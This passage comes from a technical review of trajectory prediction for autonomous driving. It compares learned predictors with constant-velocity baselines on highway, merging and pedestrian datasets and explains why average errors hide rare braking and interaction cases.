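In real traffic, it is often unclear which vehicle a driver is following or whether she is about to change lanes. The researchers therefore run a separate version of the model for each plausible combination of target lane and vehicle in front. They weight each version's forecast by how well that version explains the observed three seconds.

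This method reduced the RMSE on the German data from 3.14 m to 1.92 m. Most of the improvement did not depend on other vehicles, since a version that ignored them still reached 2.24 m. In the dense California traffic, that version did worse than constant velocity (4.67 m against 4.47 m), and taking other vehicles into account reduced the error to 4.08 m.

The model still forecasts that surrounding vehicles will keep their speed. When cars in a queue brake one after another, it can respond to a car in front that has already slowed, but it cannot forecast that this car will slow further. It also cannot predict a change in a driver's aims, such as a decision to make room for a merging car.

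Anderson and colleagues repeated the test with the more limited view of a car on the road. They removed vehicles more than 50 m away or hidden behind others and filled the gaps in the networks' input by assuming constant velocity. In California, MATF's lead over the constant-velocity model shrank from 1.06 m to 0.34 m.

### Why training favours constant speed

Training can push a network towards predicting constant speed even when braking is fairly common. Suppose ten cars are travelling at 20 m/s and look identical in the network's input data. Nine keep their speed and travel 100 m in five seconds. The tenth brakes at 3 m/s², like the car in the background example, and travels only 62.5 m. Since the inputs are identical, the network has to give all ten the same forecast, $y$ metres.

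Engineers train a network by adjusting its parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its forecasts are. If the loss is the squared error, the best forecast minimises

$$0.9\,(100-y)^2+0.1\,(62.5-y)^2$$

The minimum is at the mean of the outcomes, $y = 0.9 \times 100 + 0.1 \times 62.5 = 96.25$ m. This is 3.75 m short of the constant-speed position and 33.75 m beyond the braking car. The forecast corresponds to gentle braking at 0.3 m/s², which none of the ten drivers does.

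If the loss is the absolute error, as it is for a network trained to minimise ADE, the best forecast minimises

$$0.9\,\lvert 100-y\rvert+0.1\,\lvert 62.5-y\rvert$$

The average error is now lowest when the forecast is the median, exactly 100 m. Moving the forecast back by a metre makes it worse for nine cars and better for one, so the average error rises by 0.8 m. The forecast stays at constant speed until at least half the cars brake.

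The problem is also hard to see from the average error. With the constant-speed forecast, the average error over the ten cars is 3.75 m, although the error for the braking car is 37.5 m. The forecast that minimises squared error lowers the RMSE only from 11.86 m to 11.25 m.

The argument depends on the ten cars looking identical. Suppose instead that the input shows the vehicle in front slowing down, and that six in ten drivers in this situation brake. The best forecast is then 77.5 m under squared error and 62.5 m under absolute error. Training can therefore produce forecasts of braking, but only if the input contains a clue and the network has enough examples to learn what the clue means. A predictor that outputs several forecasts can also place one at 100 m and another at 62.5 m.

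Results from the California recordings fit this argument. *Kinematic Single Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Baselines and Applications with the NGSIM Dataset* (Mercat, El Zoghby and colleagues, 2019) compared a constant-velocity model fitted to the data with an LSTM that used only the vehicle's own past motion. At five seconds, the RMSE was 6.70 m for constant velocity and 6.26 m for the LSTM, an improvement of less than 7%. Both missed the true position by more than 2 m in 71% of cases. The LSTM had no information about the vehicle in front, which is one of the most useful clues to braking.

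Mercat and colleagues also made six constant-velocity forecasts per vehicle, each with a slightly different speed. The miss rate fell to 30%, compared with 44% for a network that made one forecast for each of six predefined manoeuvres. Varying the direction as well did not improve the results further, so the main uncertainty on these highways was how fast a vehicle would go.

### Slowdowns that the model forecast late

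*Probabilistic Prediction of Longitudinal Trajectory Considering Driving Heterogeneity with Interpretability* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) covers forecasts of speed but not of sideways movement. The data came from radars along 1.5 km of highway in Hangzhou, China. The model received five seconds of a vehicle's motion, the relative speeds and positions of up to six surrounding vehicles, and a summary of how the driver had behaved over the previous 20 seconds. It output a probability distribution for the vehicle's speed over the next four seconds.

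Overall, the model had a speed RMSE of 1.20 m/s, compared with 1.28 m/s for a plain LSTM. Wang, Gao and colleagues then looked at individual vehicles. For one whose speed fluctuated, the error was 1.33 m/s when the forecast began well before a change of speed and 0.92 m/s when it began close to the change. Only in the second case could the model distinguish slowing down from speeding up. For a vehicle at a steady speed, two forecasts had errors of 0.14 and 0.12 m/s. A third, made as the vehicle was about to slow down, had an error of 0.28 m/s. The researchers attribute this larger error to the input, which consisted mostly of steady driving and made it difficult for the model to recognise the coming slowdown.

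These are selected examples, and Wang, Gao and colleagues do not report how often the model forecast a slowdown too late. Some of the slowdowns may also have been impossible to foresee from the data. An analysis of the model's forecasts showed that they depended most on the vehicle's own past speed and acceleration, but also on information about the vehicle in front. The true speed mostly fell within the model's 95% range, so a planner that used the whole range would have allowed for the slowdown in most cases. A planner that used only the central forecast would have expected the vehicle to keep going.

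### Scoring the cases that defeat a Kalman filter

Average errors hide late forecasts like these, so researchers need a way to pick out the relevant cases. Makansi, Çiçek and colleagues (2021) used a Kalman filter to do this in *On Exposing the Challenging Long Tail in Future Prediction of Traffic Actors*. The filter estimates a road user's position and velocity from a series of noisy measurements, and can then extend the motion into the future. They ran it on every case and ranked the cases by how far its forecast was from the true position. They then scored learned predictors separately on the 1%, 2% and 3% of cases where the filter did worst.

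In the ten-car example, this test would pick out the braking car and expose the large error that the average hides.

Makansi and colleagues applied the test to pedestrians and to city driving. On nuScenes recordings seen from above, a version of the predictor Trajectron++ that makes several forecasts had a minFDE of 0.32 m over all cases and 1.02 m over the hardest 1%. For a different predictor, which uses a vehicle's own camera, the error on the hardest 1% was five times the overall error. In some of the difficult nuScenes cases, a vehicle changed direction but Trajectron++ predicted that it would continue on its previous path.

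To find out why, Makansi and colleagues examined how a network represented pedestrian cases internally. Networks tend to give similar forecasts for cases they represent similarly. The difficult cases were scattered among easy ones that resembled them, and the researchers concluded that the network's representations left out the details that set them apart.

One method of giving difficult cases more weight in training cut the camera-based predictor's error on the hardest 1% of nuScenes cases from 36.16 to 16.20, but raised its overall error from 7.10 to 14.47. For Trajectron++, the same method increased the error even on difficult cases. Makansi and colleagues instead added a term to the loss that encourages the network to represent cases of similar difficulty in similar ways, so that it can learn what difficult cases have in common. This reduced Trajectron++'s error on the hardest 1% from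 1.02 m to 0.85 m without raising the overall error. Even with this change, the network could not predict sudden, unexpected actions, such as a pedestrian turning back.

Some of the selected cases would be hard for any predictor, so a high error on them does not prove that a predictor assumes constant speed. It is more informative to compare the learned predictor's error with the Kalman filter's error on the same cases. If the learned predictor's error is about as large and in the same direction, it is probably extending the current motion too. If its error is much smaller, it has learned something about when motion changes. The main results of Makansi and colleagues compare networks with each other and omit the filter's error.

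The test would need two adjustments for highways. The filter also fails when a vehicle changes lanes or follows a bend, so researchers interested in speed should rank cases only by the error along the road. They should also check the selected tracks for measurement errors, because a faulty recording in which a car appears to jump forward would make the filter fail too. The NGSIM data contain many inaccuracies of this kind.

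Cases can also be sorted by what the road user did, as Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues did with Waymo's city recordings. For vehicles that were moving and later stopped, the LSTM's minADE was 0.58 m, compared with 1.44 m for the constant-velocity model. The LSTM had no advantage for vehicles that were standing still and later moved off, scoring 0.83 m against 0.82 m. The constant-velocity model forecasts that these vehicles will never move, so its score reflects how long they waited. The LSTM evidently learned a good deal about stopping, perhaps because many of the vehicles were already slowing down when it made its forecast.

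### Recent highway models

Newer networks have much lower average errors. In *X-TRACK*, Chugh, Neumeier and Dorn (2025) compared eleven highway models, including two of their own. Each model predicted five seconds ahead from three seconds of input. The table shows the RMSE in metres at each horizon for their main model, X-TRACK, and three others.

| Model and data | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
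| X-TRACK, Germany | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 1.31 | 2.16 |
| GFTNNv2, Germany | 0.47 | 0.61 | 1.05 | 1.75 | 2.69 |
| CS-LSTM, Germany | 0.76 | 1.77 | 3.08 | 4.66 | 6.52 |
| X-TRACK, California | 0.68 | 1.78 | 3.25 | 4.80 | 6.67 |
| GSTAN, California | 0.89 | 1.66 | 2.74 | 4.00 | 5.90 |

X-TRACK forecasts a vehicle's acceleration and rate of turn, then uses equations of motion to convert these into positions. If the network outputs zero for both, the result is the constant-velocity forecast, so the network only has to learn how vehicles deviate from constant velocity. On the German data, adding these equations reduced the error at one second from 0.48 m to 0.10 m. On the NGSIM data from California, they increased most of the errors, which Chugh and colleagues attribute to unrealistic accelerations in the recordings and the small number of training examples.

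The errors on the German recordings cannot be compared directly with those that Anderson and colleagues report. Chugh and colleagues divided the recordings by scenario and do not describe keeping any highway out of the training data, so the networks may have been tested on the same stretches of road they were trained on. They also selected equal numbers of each type of manoeuvre, because a network trained on all the data would be biased towards forecasting that vehicles stay in their lane. This balances lane changes against lane keeping but does not specifically increase the share of drivers who brake.

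X-TRACK's errors on the German data grow almost exactly with the square of the horizon, as they would if its estimate of each vehicle's acceleration were off by a small amount, about 0.17 m/s². At five seconds the RMSE was 2.16 m and the average error was 1.76 m. These figures are so close that very large errors must have been rare. At most three of the 2,747 test scenarios can have had an error as large as the 37.5 m in the braking example. Chugh and colleagues do not report how many drivers in those scenarios braked that hard, or how accurate X-TRACK's forecasts were for them.

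## Merging traffic and the gaps drivers leave

Where an on-ramp joins a highway, a driver's next move depends heavily on the surrounding vehicles. A driver already on the highway may slow down for a joining car, speed up to get ahead of it or change lanes. Displacement errors don't show whether a forecast reproduces any of this behaviour. Researchers can check this with a behavioural test, in which they define a number that measures something drivers do and calculate it for both the recordings and the forecasts.

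### Three predictors at two on-ramps

In *Beyond RMSE* (2023), Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues at the University of Leeds trained three predictors on 70% of the NGSIM recordings from US-101 and I-80. They tested them on the rest, which contained 2,935 vehicles, including 258 that had joined from an on-ramp. Each predictor used three seconds of motion to forecast the next five, and they scored only its most likely forecast.

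CSP-LSTM is a recurrent network that arranges the tracks of neighbouring vehicles in a grid around the vehicle it is forecasting. IPBT takes candidate paths from a map, combines them with possible speed profiles and uses neural networks to weight the results. It then revises forecasts in which two vehicles would collide. BIP-KM, which is not a neural network, compares possible goals, such as staying in the lane or changing to the next one, to find which best explains the vehicle's past motion. It forecasts each vehicle without accounting for any other traffic.

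CSP-LSTM had the lowest RMSE (in metres) at every horizon:

| Predictor | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSP-LSTM | 0.57 | 1.26 | 2.10 | 3.17 | 4.49 |
| IPBT | 1.16 | 1.97 | 2.98 | 4.22 | 5.62 |
| BIP-KM | 0.59 | 1.55 | 2.81 | 4.37 | 6.21 |

### Who passes the merging point first

For the first test, Srinivasan and colleagues calculated the joining vehicle's lead time at one to five seconds before it merged:

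$$T_{\text{lead}} = \frac{d_h}{v_h} - \frac{d_m}{v_m}$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the merging point and $v$ is the speed, with $h$ for the highway vehicle and $m$ for the merging vehicle. A merging vehicle 40 m away at 20 m/s reaches the point in two seconds. If the highway vehicle is 75 m away at 25 m/s, it takes three seconds, so the merging vehicle has a lead of one second.

In the recordings, the vehicle with a clear lead always went first. All three predictors reproduced this pattern on both highways, with an R² above 0.99 (1 would be an exact match). BIP-KM did as well as the other two, although it had the highest five-second RMSE and no information about other vehicles. The lead time is calculated as if both vehicles keep their speed, so a predictor can pass this test by extending each vehicle's motion separately. The constant-velocity model would presumably pass too. A good result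 is therefore weak evidence that a predictor has learned how drivers respond to each other.

### Lane changes made because of other vehicles

A highway driver sometimes moves over to let a joining vehicle in. To test for these courtesy lane changes, Srinivasan and colleagues compared how often highway vehicles changed lanes with and without a conflict, which they defined as the two vehicles being due to reach the merging point within one second of each other. On US-101, looking back five seconds from the merge, they found a statistically significant difference for human drivers (p = 0.0367) but not in the forecasts of any of the three predictors.

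This result is weak evidence by itself. The drivers showed the difference at only one of five look-back times on US-101 and at none on I-80, where congestion left less room to change lanes. Ten independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 40% of the time by chance. The number of lane changes is more informative. CSP-LSTM forecast very few lane changes, always fewer than the other two predictors, despite its lower RMSE. On I-80, IPBT came close to the drivers' frequency of lane changes in conflicts up to four seconds before the merge.

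When a self-driving vehicle on the ramp fails to predict a courtesy lane change, it usually waits for a gap that was about to open anyway. Predicting a lane change that doesn't happen is more dangerous, because the vehicle may pull out in front of a car that stays in its lane.

Drivers also change lanes to avoid getting stuck behind someone slower. The measure was time to collision, which is the distance to the vehicle in front divided by the difference in speed. A car 30 m behind another and 5 m/s faster has a time to collision of six seconds. On US-101, drivers moved to a faster lane more often when time to collision was short, and the effect was clearer over longer time windows. On I-80, they changed lanes at a steady rate regardless of the time window.

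CSP-LSTM and BIP-KM reproduced much of the US-101 pattern, but IPBT forecast a steady rate of lane changes there, much like that of the drivers on I-80. On I-80, all three predictors matched the drivers poorly beyond a one-second window, and BIP-KM tended to forecast too many lane changes. Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that the predictors either gave the same rate for every window or repeated one highway's pattern on the other. A constant rate of lane changes is different from a constant speed or gap, so these forecasts are not time-invariant in the strict sense. Training on data from both highways did not ensure that the predictors would distinguish the two kinds of traffic.

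### Gaps during lane changes

Srinivasan and colleagues tested gaps by drawing a box around each vehicle, with a margin of 0.3 m on every side, and counting how often two boxes overlapped. They placed the forecast vehicle among the recorded positions of all the others. Overlaps occurred in under 1% of interactions, but the forecasts generally produced more of them than the drivers did, with or without a lane change. CSP-LSTM did badly in merging traffic on I-80, the more congested highway. IPBT, the only predictor that checks for collisions, was no better than BIP-KM in most merging cases.

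The recorded vehicles could not react to the forecast vehicle, so some overlaps may reflect small timing errors that real drivers would have corrected. The test also detects only near-contact, so a forecast that left a gap of 3 m where the driver left 15 m would still pass.

### How a low average hides wrong gaps

Few vehicles in a recording interact closely with others, so errors in predicting those few hardly affect the average. In the Leeds test data, about 9% of vehicles had joined from a ramp. Suppose predictor A is off by 4 m for these vehicles and by 1 m for the rest, an average error of 1.27 m. Predictor B is off by 1 m for the joining vehicles and 1.4 m for the rest, an average of 1.36 m. Predictor A has the lower average although its error for joining vehicles is four times as large. Training on an average loss also gives these vehicles little weight, as it does the rare braking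 car on the highway.

Displacement error also ignores which way a forecast is wrong. If a merging car is 5 m behind the car in front, a forecast 4 m too far forward gives a predicted gap of 1 m and one 4 m too far back gives 9 m, but both have the same displacement error. The predicted gap also depends on the forecasts for both cars. If the car in front is forecast 4 m too far back and the merging car 4 m too far forward, their predicted positions overlap, although neither error would matter on an empty road.

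### Forecasts with only one order of passing

A predictor that outputs several forecasts can allow for either car going first in a merge. But sometimes all its forecasts show the same outcome, a failure known as mode collapse. If every forecast has the other car waiting, the planner may not prepare for it to go first.

Hugenholtz, Meszaros and colleagues (2025), in *Mode Collapse Happens*, searched the nuScenes dataset for pairs of vehicles whose paths were separate at first but later met, with the two vehicles reaching the shared stretch less than six seconds apart. Only 351 of 16,756 pairs (2.1%) qualified, and 41 of those were in the test set.

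To determine who went first, Hugenholtz and colleagues imagined a line from one vehicle to the other and added up how far it turned. It turns clockwise for one order and anticlockwise for the other. They also simulated one vehicle speeding up gently while the other slowed down, and vice versa, to find out which orders were still possible without a collision. They scored forecasts only while both were possible, using these measures:

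- The correct rate is how often the most likely forecast has the true order.
- The covered rate is how often at least one forecast has it.
- The collapse rate is how often the forecasts leave out an order that is still possible.
- The time to correct prediction is how long before the outcome becomes inevitable the predictor makes its last wrong forecast. A longer time is better.

The main predictor in the test was AgentFormer, a neural network that forecasts all vehicles in a scene together and gave five forecasts for each scene. In one example, both orders remained possible for eleven half-second steps. In nine of these, all five forecasts had the same order, which was the true one, for a collapse rate of 82%. In the other two steps, the forecasts included both orders, but AgentFormer rated the wrong one as more likely.

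The table compares AgentFormer with the constant-velocity model and an "oracle" that was given each vehicle's true path but not its future speed. The last two rows cover all vehicles in the test data.

| Measure, six-second horizon | AgentFormer | Constant velocity | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rate | 74.0% | 80.6% | 86.0% |
| Covered rate | 89.3% | 80.6% | 100% |
| Collapse rate | 69.8% | 100% | 18.6% |
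| Pairs correct from the start | 56.1% | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Pairs still wrong at the last moment | 9.8% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Mean time to correct prediction | 1.9 s | 2.3 s | 2.4 s |
| ADE of most likely forecast | 3.88 m | 3.64 m | 3.84 m |
| minADE | 2.86 m | 3.64 m | 3.56 m |

The constant-velocity model makes only one forecast, so its collapse rate must be 100%. Even so, it predicted the right order of passing more often than AgentFormer's most likely forecast did. As in the Leeds study, the order usually follows from current speeds and distances. AgentFormer did better when all five of its forecasts counted, which would help a planner that considers all of them. It also had the lowest minADE, lower than that of the oracle, which never missed the true order. A low minADE therefore doesn't guarantee that the forecasts include both orders.

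The differences between the models involve only a few of the 41 pairs. At the last moment, AgentFormer's most likely forecast was wrong for four pairs and the constant-velocity forecast for one. Only six pairs had recordings long enough to cover the full six seconds. Hugenholtz and colleagues also tested a fourth model, Categorical Traffic Transformer, but could not reproduce its published results.

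A high collapse rate isn't necessarily dangerous, since it includes physically possible orders that drivers would be unlikely to choose. The more worrying cases are the two pairs for which none of AgentFormer's five forecasts had the true order just before it became inevitable. Hugenholtz and colleagues did not let a planner act on the forecasts, so it's unknown whether these errors would have led to a collision.

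### Constructed near-ties

Recordings contain few close calls, but researchers can construct them. In *Generic Prediction Architecture Considering both Rational and Irrational Driving Behaviors*, Hu, Sun and Tomizuka (2019) trained a network on recordings of a roundabout and then invented four scenes. They kept the past motion of a car on the roundabout the same and changed only how fast a second car had been approaching the entrance.

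At 4 m/s and 8 m/s, none of the forecasts contained a collision. At 6 m/s all of them did, and at 7 m/s more than half. Hu and colleagues checked that either car could have avoided the collision by braking in time. The collisions probably depended on speed because one car had a clear lead at the lowest and highest speeds, whereas at the speeds in between one car had to give way, and the network often failed to forecast this. For forecasts one second ahead, its RMSE on recorded traffic was 0.51 m for the entering car and 0.70 m for the other car, which did not reveal the problem.

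Hu and colleagues then added forecasts from a planning model, which assumes that drivers try to keep their distance, stay near the speed limit and avoid strong acceleration. In one scene, this reduced the share of forecasts with a collision from 0.7 to 0.3. Adding more of the planning model's forecasts would have brought the share close to zero, but some drivers take risks, and the remaining forecast collisions serve as a warning to the ego vehicle.

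### A car-following rule inside a network

Another remedy is to build a rule about gaps into the network itself. The Intelligent Driver Model, which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000) introduced in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, calculates a driver's acceleration from her speed $v$, her gap $s$ and the speed $\Delta v$ at which she is closing in on the vehicle in front:

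$$\dot v = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $a$ is her maximum acceleration and $v_0$ the speed she would choose on an empty road. The second term in the brackets reduces her acceleration as she nears that speed. The third makes her brake when her gap is too small compared with the desired gap $s^*$, which is

$$s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

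In this formula, $s_0$ is the gap the driver leaves in standing traffic, $T$ is her preferred time headway and $b$ is her comfortable braking rate. For German motorways, Treiber and colleagues used a headway of 1.6 s, with $a$ = 0.73 m/s², $b$ = 1.67 m/s² and $v_0$ = 120 km/h. If $s_0$ is 2 m and both vehicles travel at the same speed, the desired gap is 18 m at 10 m/s, 34 m at 20 m/s and 50 m at 30 m/s. If she is travelling at 20 m/s and approaching the vehicle ahead at 5 m/s, the desired gap rises to 79 m, so she starts braking early.

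*Learning an Interpretable Model for Driver Behavior Prediction with Inductive Biases* (Arbabi, Tavernini and colleagues, 2022) puts this formula at the output of a neural network. From three seconds of motion, the network estimates the five quantities that describe a driver ($v_0$, $s_0$, $T$, $a$ and $b$) and how much attention she is paying to the vehicle in front and to a vehicle on the ramp. The formula gives one acceleration for following each of these vehicles, and the forecast is the average of the two, weighted by attention. The model treats a driver who gives way to the joining vehicle as if she were already following it.

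In 2,100 simulated runs of merging traffic, this network's forecasts led to a collision in 0.9% of cases. The rate was 2.4% for a similar network without the formula and between 6.3% and 10.5% for three other networks. The comparison with the similar network is the fairest, because the other three had learned to predict only one step at a time. Even that comparison may overstate the formula's benefit, because the simulated drivers followed the Intelligent Driver Model. Arbabi and colleagues leave open how much of the improvement would carry over to real traffic.

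### What the rule still holds constant

The driver's attention can change during a forecast, but the network estimates the other five quantities once and keeps them fixed. Arbabi and colleagues concede that this may be unrealistic because people often drive inconsistently.

A driver's preferred headway does seem to change during a merge. Suppose a car joins 15 m in front of a driver, with both at 20 m/s. With the values above, she wants a gap of 34 m, so the formula predicts that she will brake at 3.1 m/s². Real drivers react more calmly. *A formulation of the relaxation phenomenon for lane changing dynamics* (2019) describes how they accept a short gap after a lane change and let it widen gradually. For her to hold her speed at 15 m under the formula, her preferred headway would have to drop from 1.6 s to about 0.6 s and then recover. Some earlier models temporarily change a parameter to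 reproduce this behaviour. A network that sets one headway for the whole forecast can represent a driver who always follows closely or one who always keeps her distance, but not one who starts close and then drops back.

Even in ordinary congested traffic, drivers don't settle at a fixed gap. Tian, Treiber and colleagues (2014), in *Microscopic driving theory with oscillatory congested states*, found that when two vehicles are moving at nearly the same speed, the gap increases linearly with speed, much as the formula assumes. Most of the time, however, drivers were speeding up or slowing down around their desired gap. With its usual parameter values, the formula instead brings the driver smoothly to a steady gap if the vehicle in front keeps its speed.

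## Pedestrians and the strength of the constant-velocity model

Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019), in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, found that the constant-velocity model beat some of the best neural networks of the time. This is surprising because pedestrians can stop or turn round within a single step, so one might expect the model to do worse for them than for cars.

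The experiments used the ETH and UCY datasets, which contain 1,950 pedestrians in five scenes from places such as university campuses and pedestrian zones. Each network was trained on four scenes and tested on the fifth, and this was repeated so that every scene served as the test. Each predictor received 3.2 seconds of a pedestrian's track (eight positions, 0.4 seconds apart) and forecast the next 4.8 seconds. The constant-velocity model used only the last two positions.

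The table gives the ADE in metres for predictors that make a single forecast. RED encodes the past track with a recurrent network, then uses a simpler network to produce the forecast. SR-LSTM repeatedly adjusts each pedestrian's forecast to take account of the forecasts for neighbouring pedestrians. The last two columns show results for a small feed-forward network and a plain LSTM.

| Test scene | Constant velocity | RED | SR-LSTM | Feed-forward | LSTM |
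|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH-Uni | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Hotel | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 1.59 | 2.91 |
| Zara1 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Zara2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| UCY-Uni | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Average | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.99 |

Constant velocity had the lowest average error, but its lead over RED came almost entirely from one scene, Hotel. Without Hotel, constant velocity would average 0.42 m and RED 0.43 m. The LSTM's average would drop from 0.99 m to 0.51 m.

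### The direction of walking in the Hotel scene

In the Hotel scene, most people walk at right angles to the main direction in the other four scenes. The LSTM's forecasts there ended an average of 6.07 m from the true position. A person walking at a typical speed of 1.3 m/s covers 6.2 m in 4.8 seconds, so the error was about as large as the distance walked.

This can happen even if people in Hotel walk the same way as people elsewhere, as long as their tracks run along a different axis of the coordinate system. Such a change doesn't affect the constant-velocity model, because rotating a track by 90° rotates its forecast by 90° too. A network that receives coordinates isn't guaranteed to behave this way. If the x-coordinate changes much more than the y-coordinate in most training tracks, the network can reduce its training error by forecasting movement mainly along x. It can also learn that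 people at certain coordinates tend to turn a certain way, although the same coordinates mark a different place in another scene.

Schöller and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the input to the feed-forward network and RED. They first replaced absolute positions with the steps between them, so that the networks could not associate a place with a movement. They then added a random rotation to each training track, so that no direction dominated. The feed-forward network's ADE in Hotel fell from 1.59 m to 0.45 m after the first change and to 0.30 m after the second. Its average over all five scenes fell from 0.74 m to 0.44 m and then to 0.42 m. The number of training tracks stayed the same, so the improvement did not come from extra data.

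Schöller and colleagues did not repeat this experiment with the LSTM, so the direction of walking may not explain all of its error. The LSTM forecasts each step from its own previous output, and they suspect that its errors accumulated from step to step.

In Hotel, a forecast that assumed no change over time was nearly right, unlike such forecasts for braking drivers. The networks failed there because they applied a pattern learned in other places. Random rotation removes directional bias, but it would not remove the patterns that a predictor learns on one type of road and applies to another.

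### Shorter histories and added neighbours

Schöller and colleagues ran two more experiments to test whether the networks benefited from a longer history of a pedestrian's motion and from the tracks of nearby pedestrians. They kept the relative steps and random rotations.

For the first, they calculated how strongly a forecast responded to small changes in each past step. The latest step accounted for 68.2% of the response in the feed-forward network and 80.3% in RED, and the step before it for about 8% in each. They then retrained both networks with shorter and shorter histories. With a single step, the average ADE was 0.41 m for the feed-forward network and 0.40 m for RED, compared with 0.42 m and 0.41 m with the full history. The earlier steps added little because the past steps were so similar to each other (their correlations were at least 0.91).

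In the second experiment, the networks also received the tracks of the 12 nearest pedestrians. One version used the neighbours' past positions, and another used their true future positions, which no vehicle could have in advance.

| Information about neighbours | Feed-forward, ADE | RED, ADE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 m | 0.41 m |
| Past positions | 0.47 m | 0.45 m |
| True future positions | 0.44 m | 0.44 m |

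Neither version reduced the ADE. In one case, the feed-forward network predicted that a pedestrian would walk into people who were standing still, although its input included their future positions. A network could in principle learn to ignore useless inputs, so the higher errors suggest that these networks learned chance patterns from a small training set. Schöller and colleagues conclude that interactions between pedestrians are either too hard to predict or too weak, on average, to affect the error much.

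### Measuring the use of neighbours with Shapley values

That experiment involved two fairly simple networks. In Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *You Mostly Walk Alone*, the subject is how much more advanced predictors use neighbours once training is over. The method comes from game theory, where Shapley values divide the winnings of a team among its players. Here the players are the predictor's inputs and the winnings are the accuracy of its forecast. The share of input $i$ is

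$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|S|}}\Big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\Big)$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs and $v(S)$ is the accuracy with only the inputs in $S$. The formula adds input $i$ to every possible combination of the others and averages the improvement.

Suppose a predictor has two inputs, a pedestrian's own past and one neighbour. Its error is 3 m with neither, 2.8 m with only the neighbour, 0.5 m with only the past and 0.4 m with both. Adding the neighbour reduces the error by 0.2 m when the past is missing and by 0.1 m when it is present, so the neighbour's share is the average, 0.15 m. The share of the pedestrian's own past is the average of 2.5 m and 2.4 m, or 2.45 m. The two shares add up to the total improvement of 2.6 m.

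Makansi and colleagues left out a neighbour by cutting the connection through which the network receives information about that person. They left out the pedestrian's own past by replacing it with the track of someone standing still. Few neighbours matter at any one time, so they took the largest share for any one neighbour in each case and averaged these shares over the dataset. As a check, they inserted a road user from another moment or scene, whose presence should make no difference.

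They applied the method to Trajectron++, to a modified version of it, and to PECNet, which first forecasts where a pedestrian will end up. On ETH and UCY, on drone recordings from Stanford's campus and on nuScenes, the neighbours' share was close to zero and almost the same as that of the inserted stranger. Removing every neighbour raised the minADE of Trajectron++ only from 0.30 m to 0.31 m on ETH and UCY, and did not change it on nuScenes, which also includes vehicles.

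The result was different for recordings of professional basketball, where players constantly react to each other. Removing the neighbours raised the minADE of Trajectron++ by 36%, and real neighbours had a much larger share than inserted ones.

Neighbours may influence how people move even when their share is near zero, because the predictor may have failed to learn that influence. The basketball result shows that these networks can learn interactions when the training data contain enough of them. Ordinary recordings of pedestrians and traffic probably contain too few, or their effect disappears in the average, as it does for merging cars.

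### One forecast against the best of twenty

Schöller and colleagues compared the constant-velocity model with networks scored on the best of 20 forecasts by giving it 20 forecasts too, each turned by a random angle with a standard deviation of 25°. Its best forecast had an average ADE of 0.28 m, compared with 0.32 m for Social GAN. But Social GAN was better in three of the five scenes, and the two averages are equal if the Hotel scene is left out.

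In *Evaluating Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Methods with Respect to Autonomous Driving*, Uhlemann, Fent and Lienkamp (2023) tested five networks, most of them newer, on the same scenes. AgentFormer was the most accurate when only the best of 20 forecasts was scored, with an ADE of 0.233 m. When each network made a single forecast, Trajectron++ was the most accurate of the five at 0.555 m, but the constant-velocity model did better, at 0.52 m. Schöller and colleagues report a lower error for the constant-velocity model, 0.39 m, probably in part because they included tracks with as few as two future positions. Errors from different studies of these scenes are therefore only roughly comparable.

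Uhlemann and colleagues attribute the networks' disadvantage mainly to people standing still. The networks predicted that they would start walking, probably because the training scenes contain few such people, while the constant-velocity model correctly predicted that they would stay still. Every predictor failed in an example where a pedestrian switched between standing and walking. A self-driving vehicle needs to predict this kind of change when somebody is waiting at the kerb.

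Newer networks clearly beat constant velocity when only the best of 20 forecasts counts. *TrajEvo* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2025) reports an average minADE of 0.20 m for MoFlow, a 2025 network, and 0.47 m for constant velocity with 20 random variations. In Hotel, the figures were 0.11 m and 0.27 m, so networks no longer lose to constant velocity in that scene under this scoring. MoFlow lost its lead when it was tested on the Stanford drone recordings without retraining. For one of the five training splits, its minADE there was 17.3 pixels, compared with 16.3 for the varied constant-velocity forecasts and 46.8 for Trajectron++. EigenTrajectory, another recent network, still beat constant velocity with 14.5.

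### Pedestrians in city traffic

None of the ETH and UCY scenes shows what a self-driving vehicle encounters in city traffic. For *Snapshot*, Uhlemann, Zhou and colleagues (2024) extracted more than a million pedestrian samples from Argoverse 2, which includes lanes and crossings. They scored one six-second forecast for each of 126,996 test tracks. Constant velocity had an ADE of 0.793 m, compared with 0.693 m for QCNet, a leading network for forecasting all kinds of road users, and 0.567 m for their own network, Snapshot.

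This is the strongest evidence here against the constant-velocity model, because the test is large and gives each predictor only one attempt. Removing the map raised Snapshot's ADE from 0.565 m to 0.647 m, while removing the neighbours raised it only to 0.583 m. Even without the map, Snapshot did much better than constant velocity. Measurement noise may partly explain this, since a network can learn to allow for it. Argoverse 2 records ten positions per second, and if the constant-velocity model takes its speed from the last two, an error of 2 cm in one of them shifts the six-second forecast by 1.2 m.

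A test in Tartu, Estonia, had the opposite result. Zabolotnii, Muhammad and Muhammad, in *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving*, ran four networks in a self-driving car's software and replayed 4 hours and 15 minutes of the car's sensor recordings. The networks used the tracks that the car's own detector and tracker produced. The table gives the average error in metres over 4.8 seconds, updated as each pedestrian moved and counting only the best forecast.

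| Predictor | 1 forecast | 5 forecasts | 10 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
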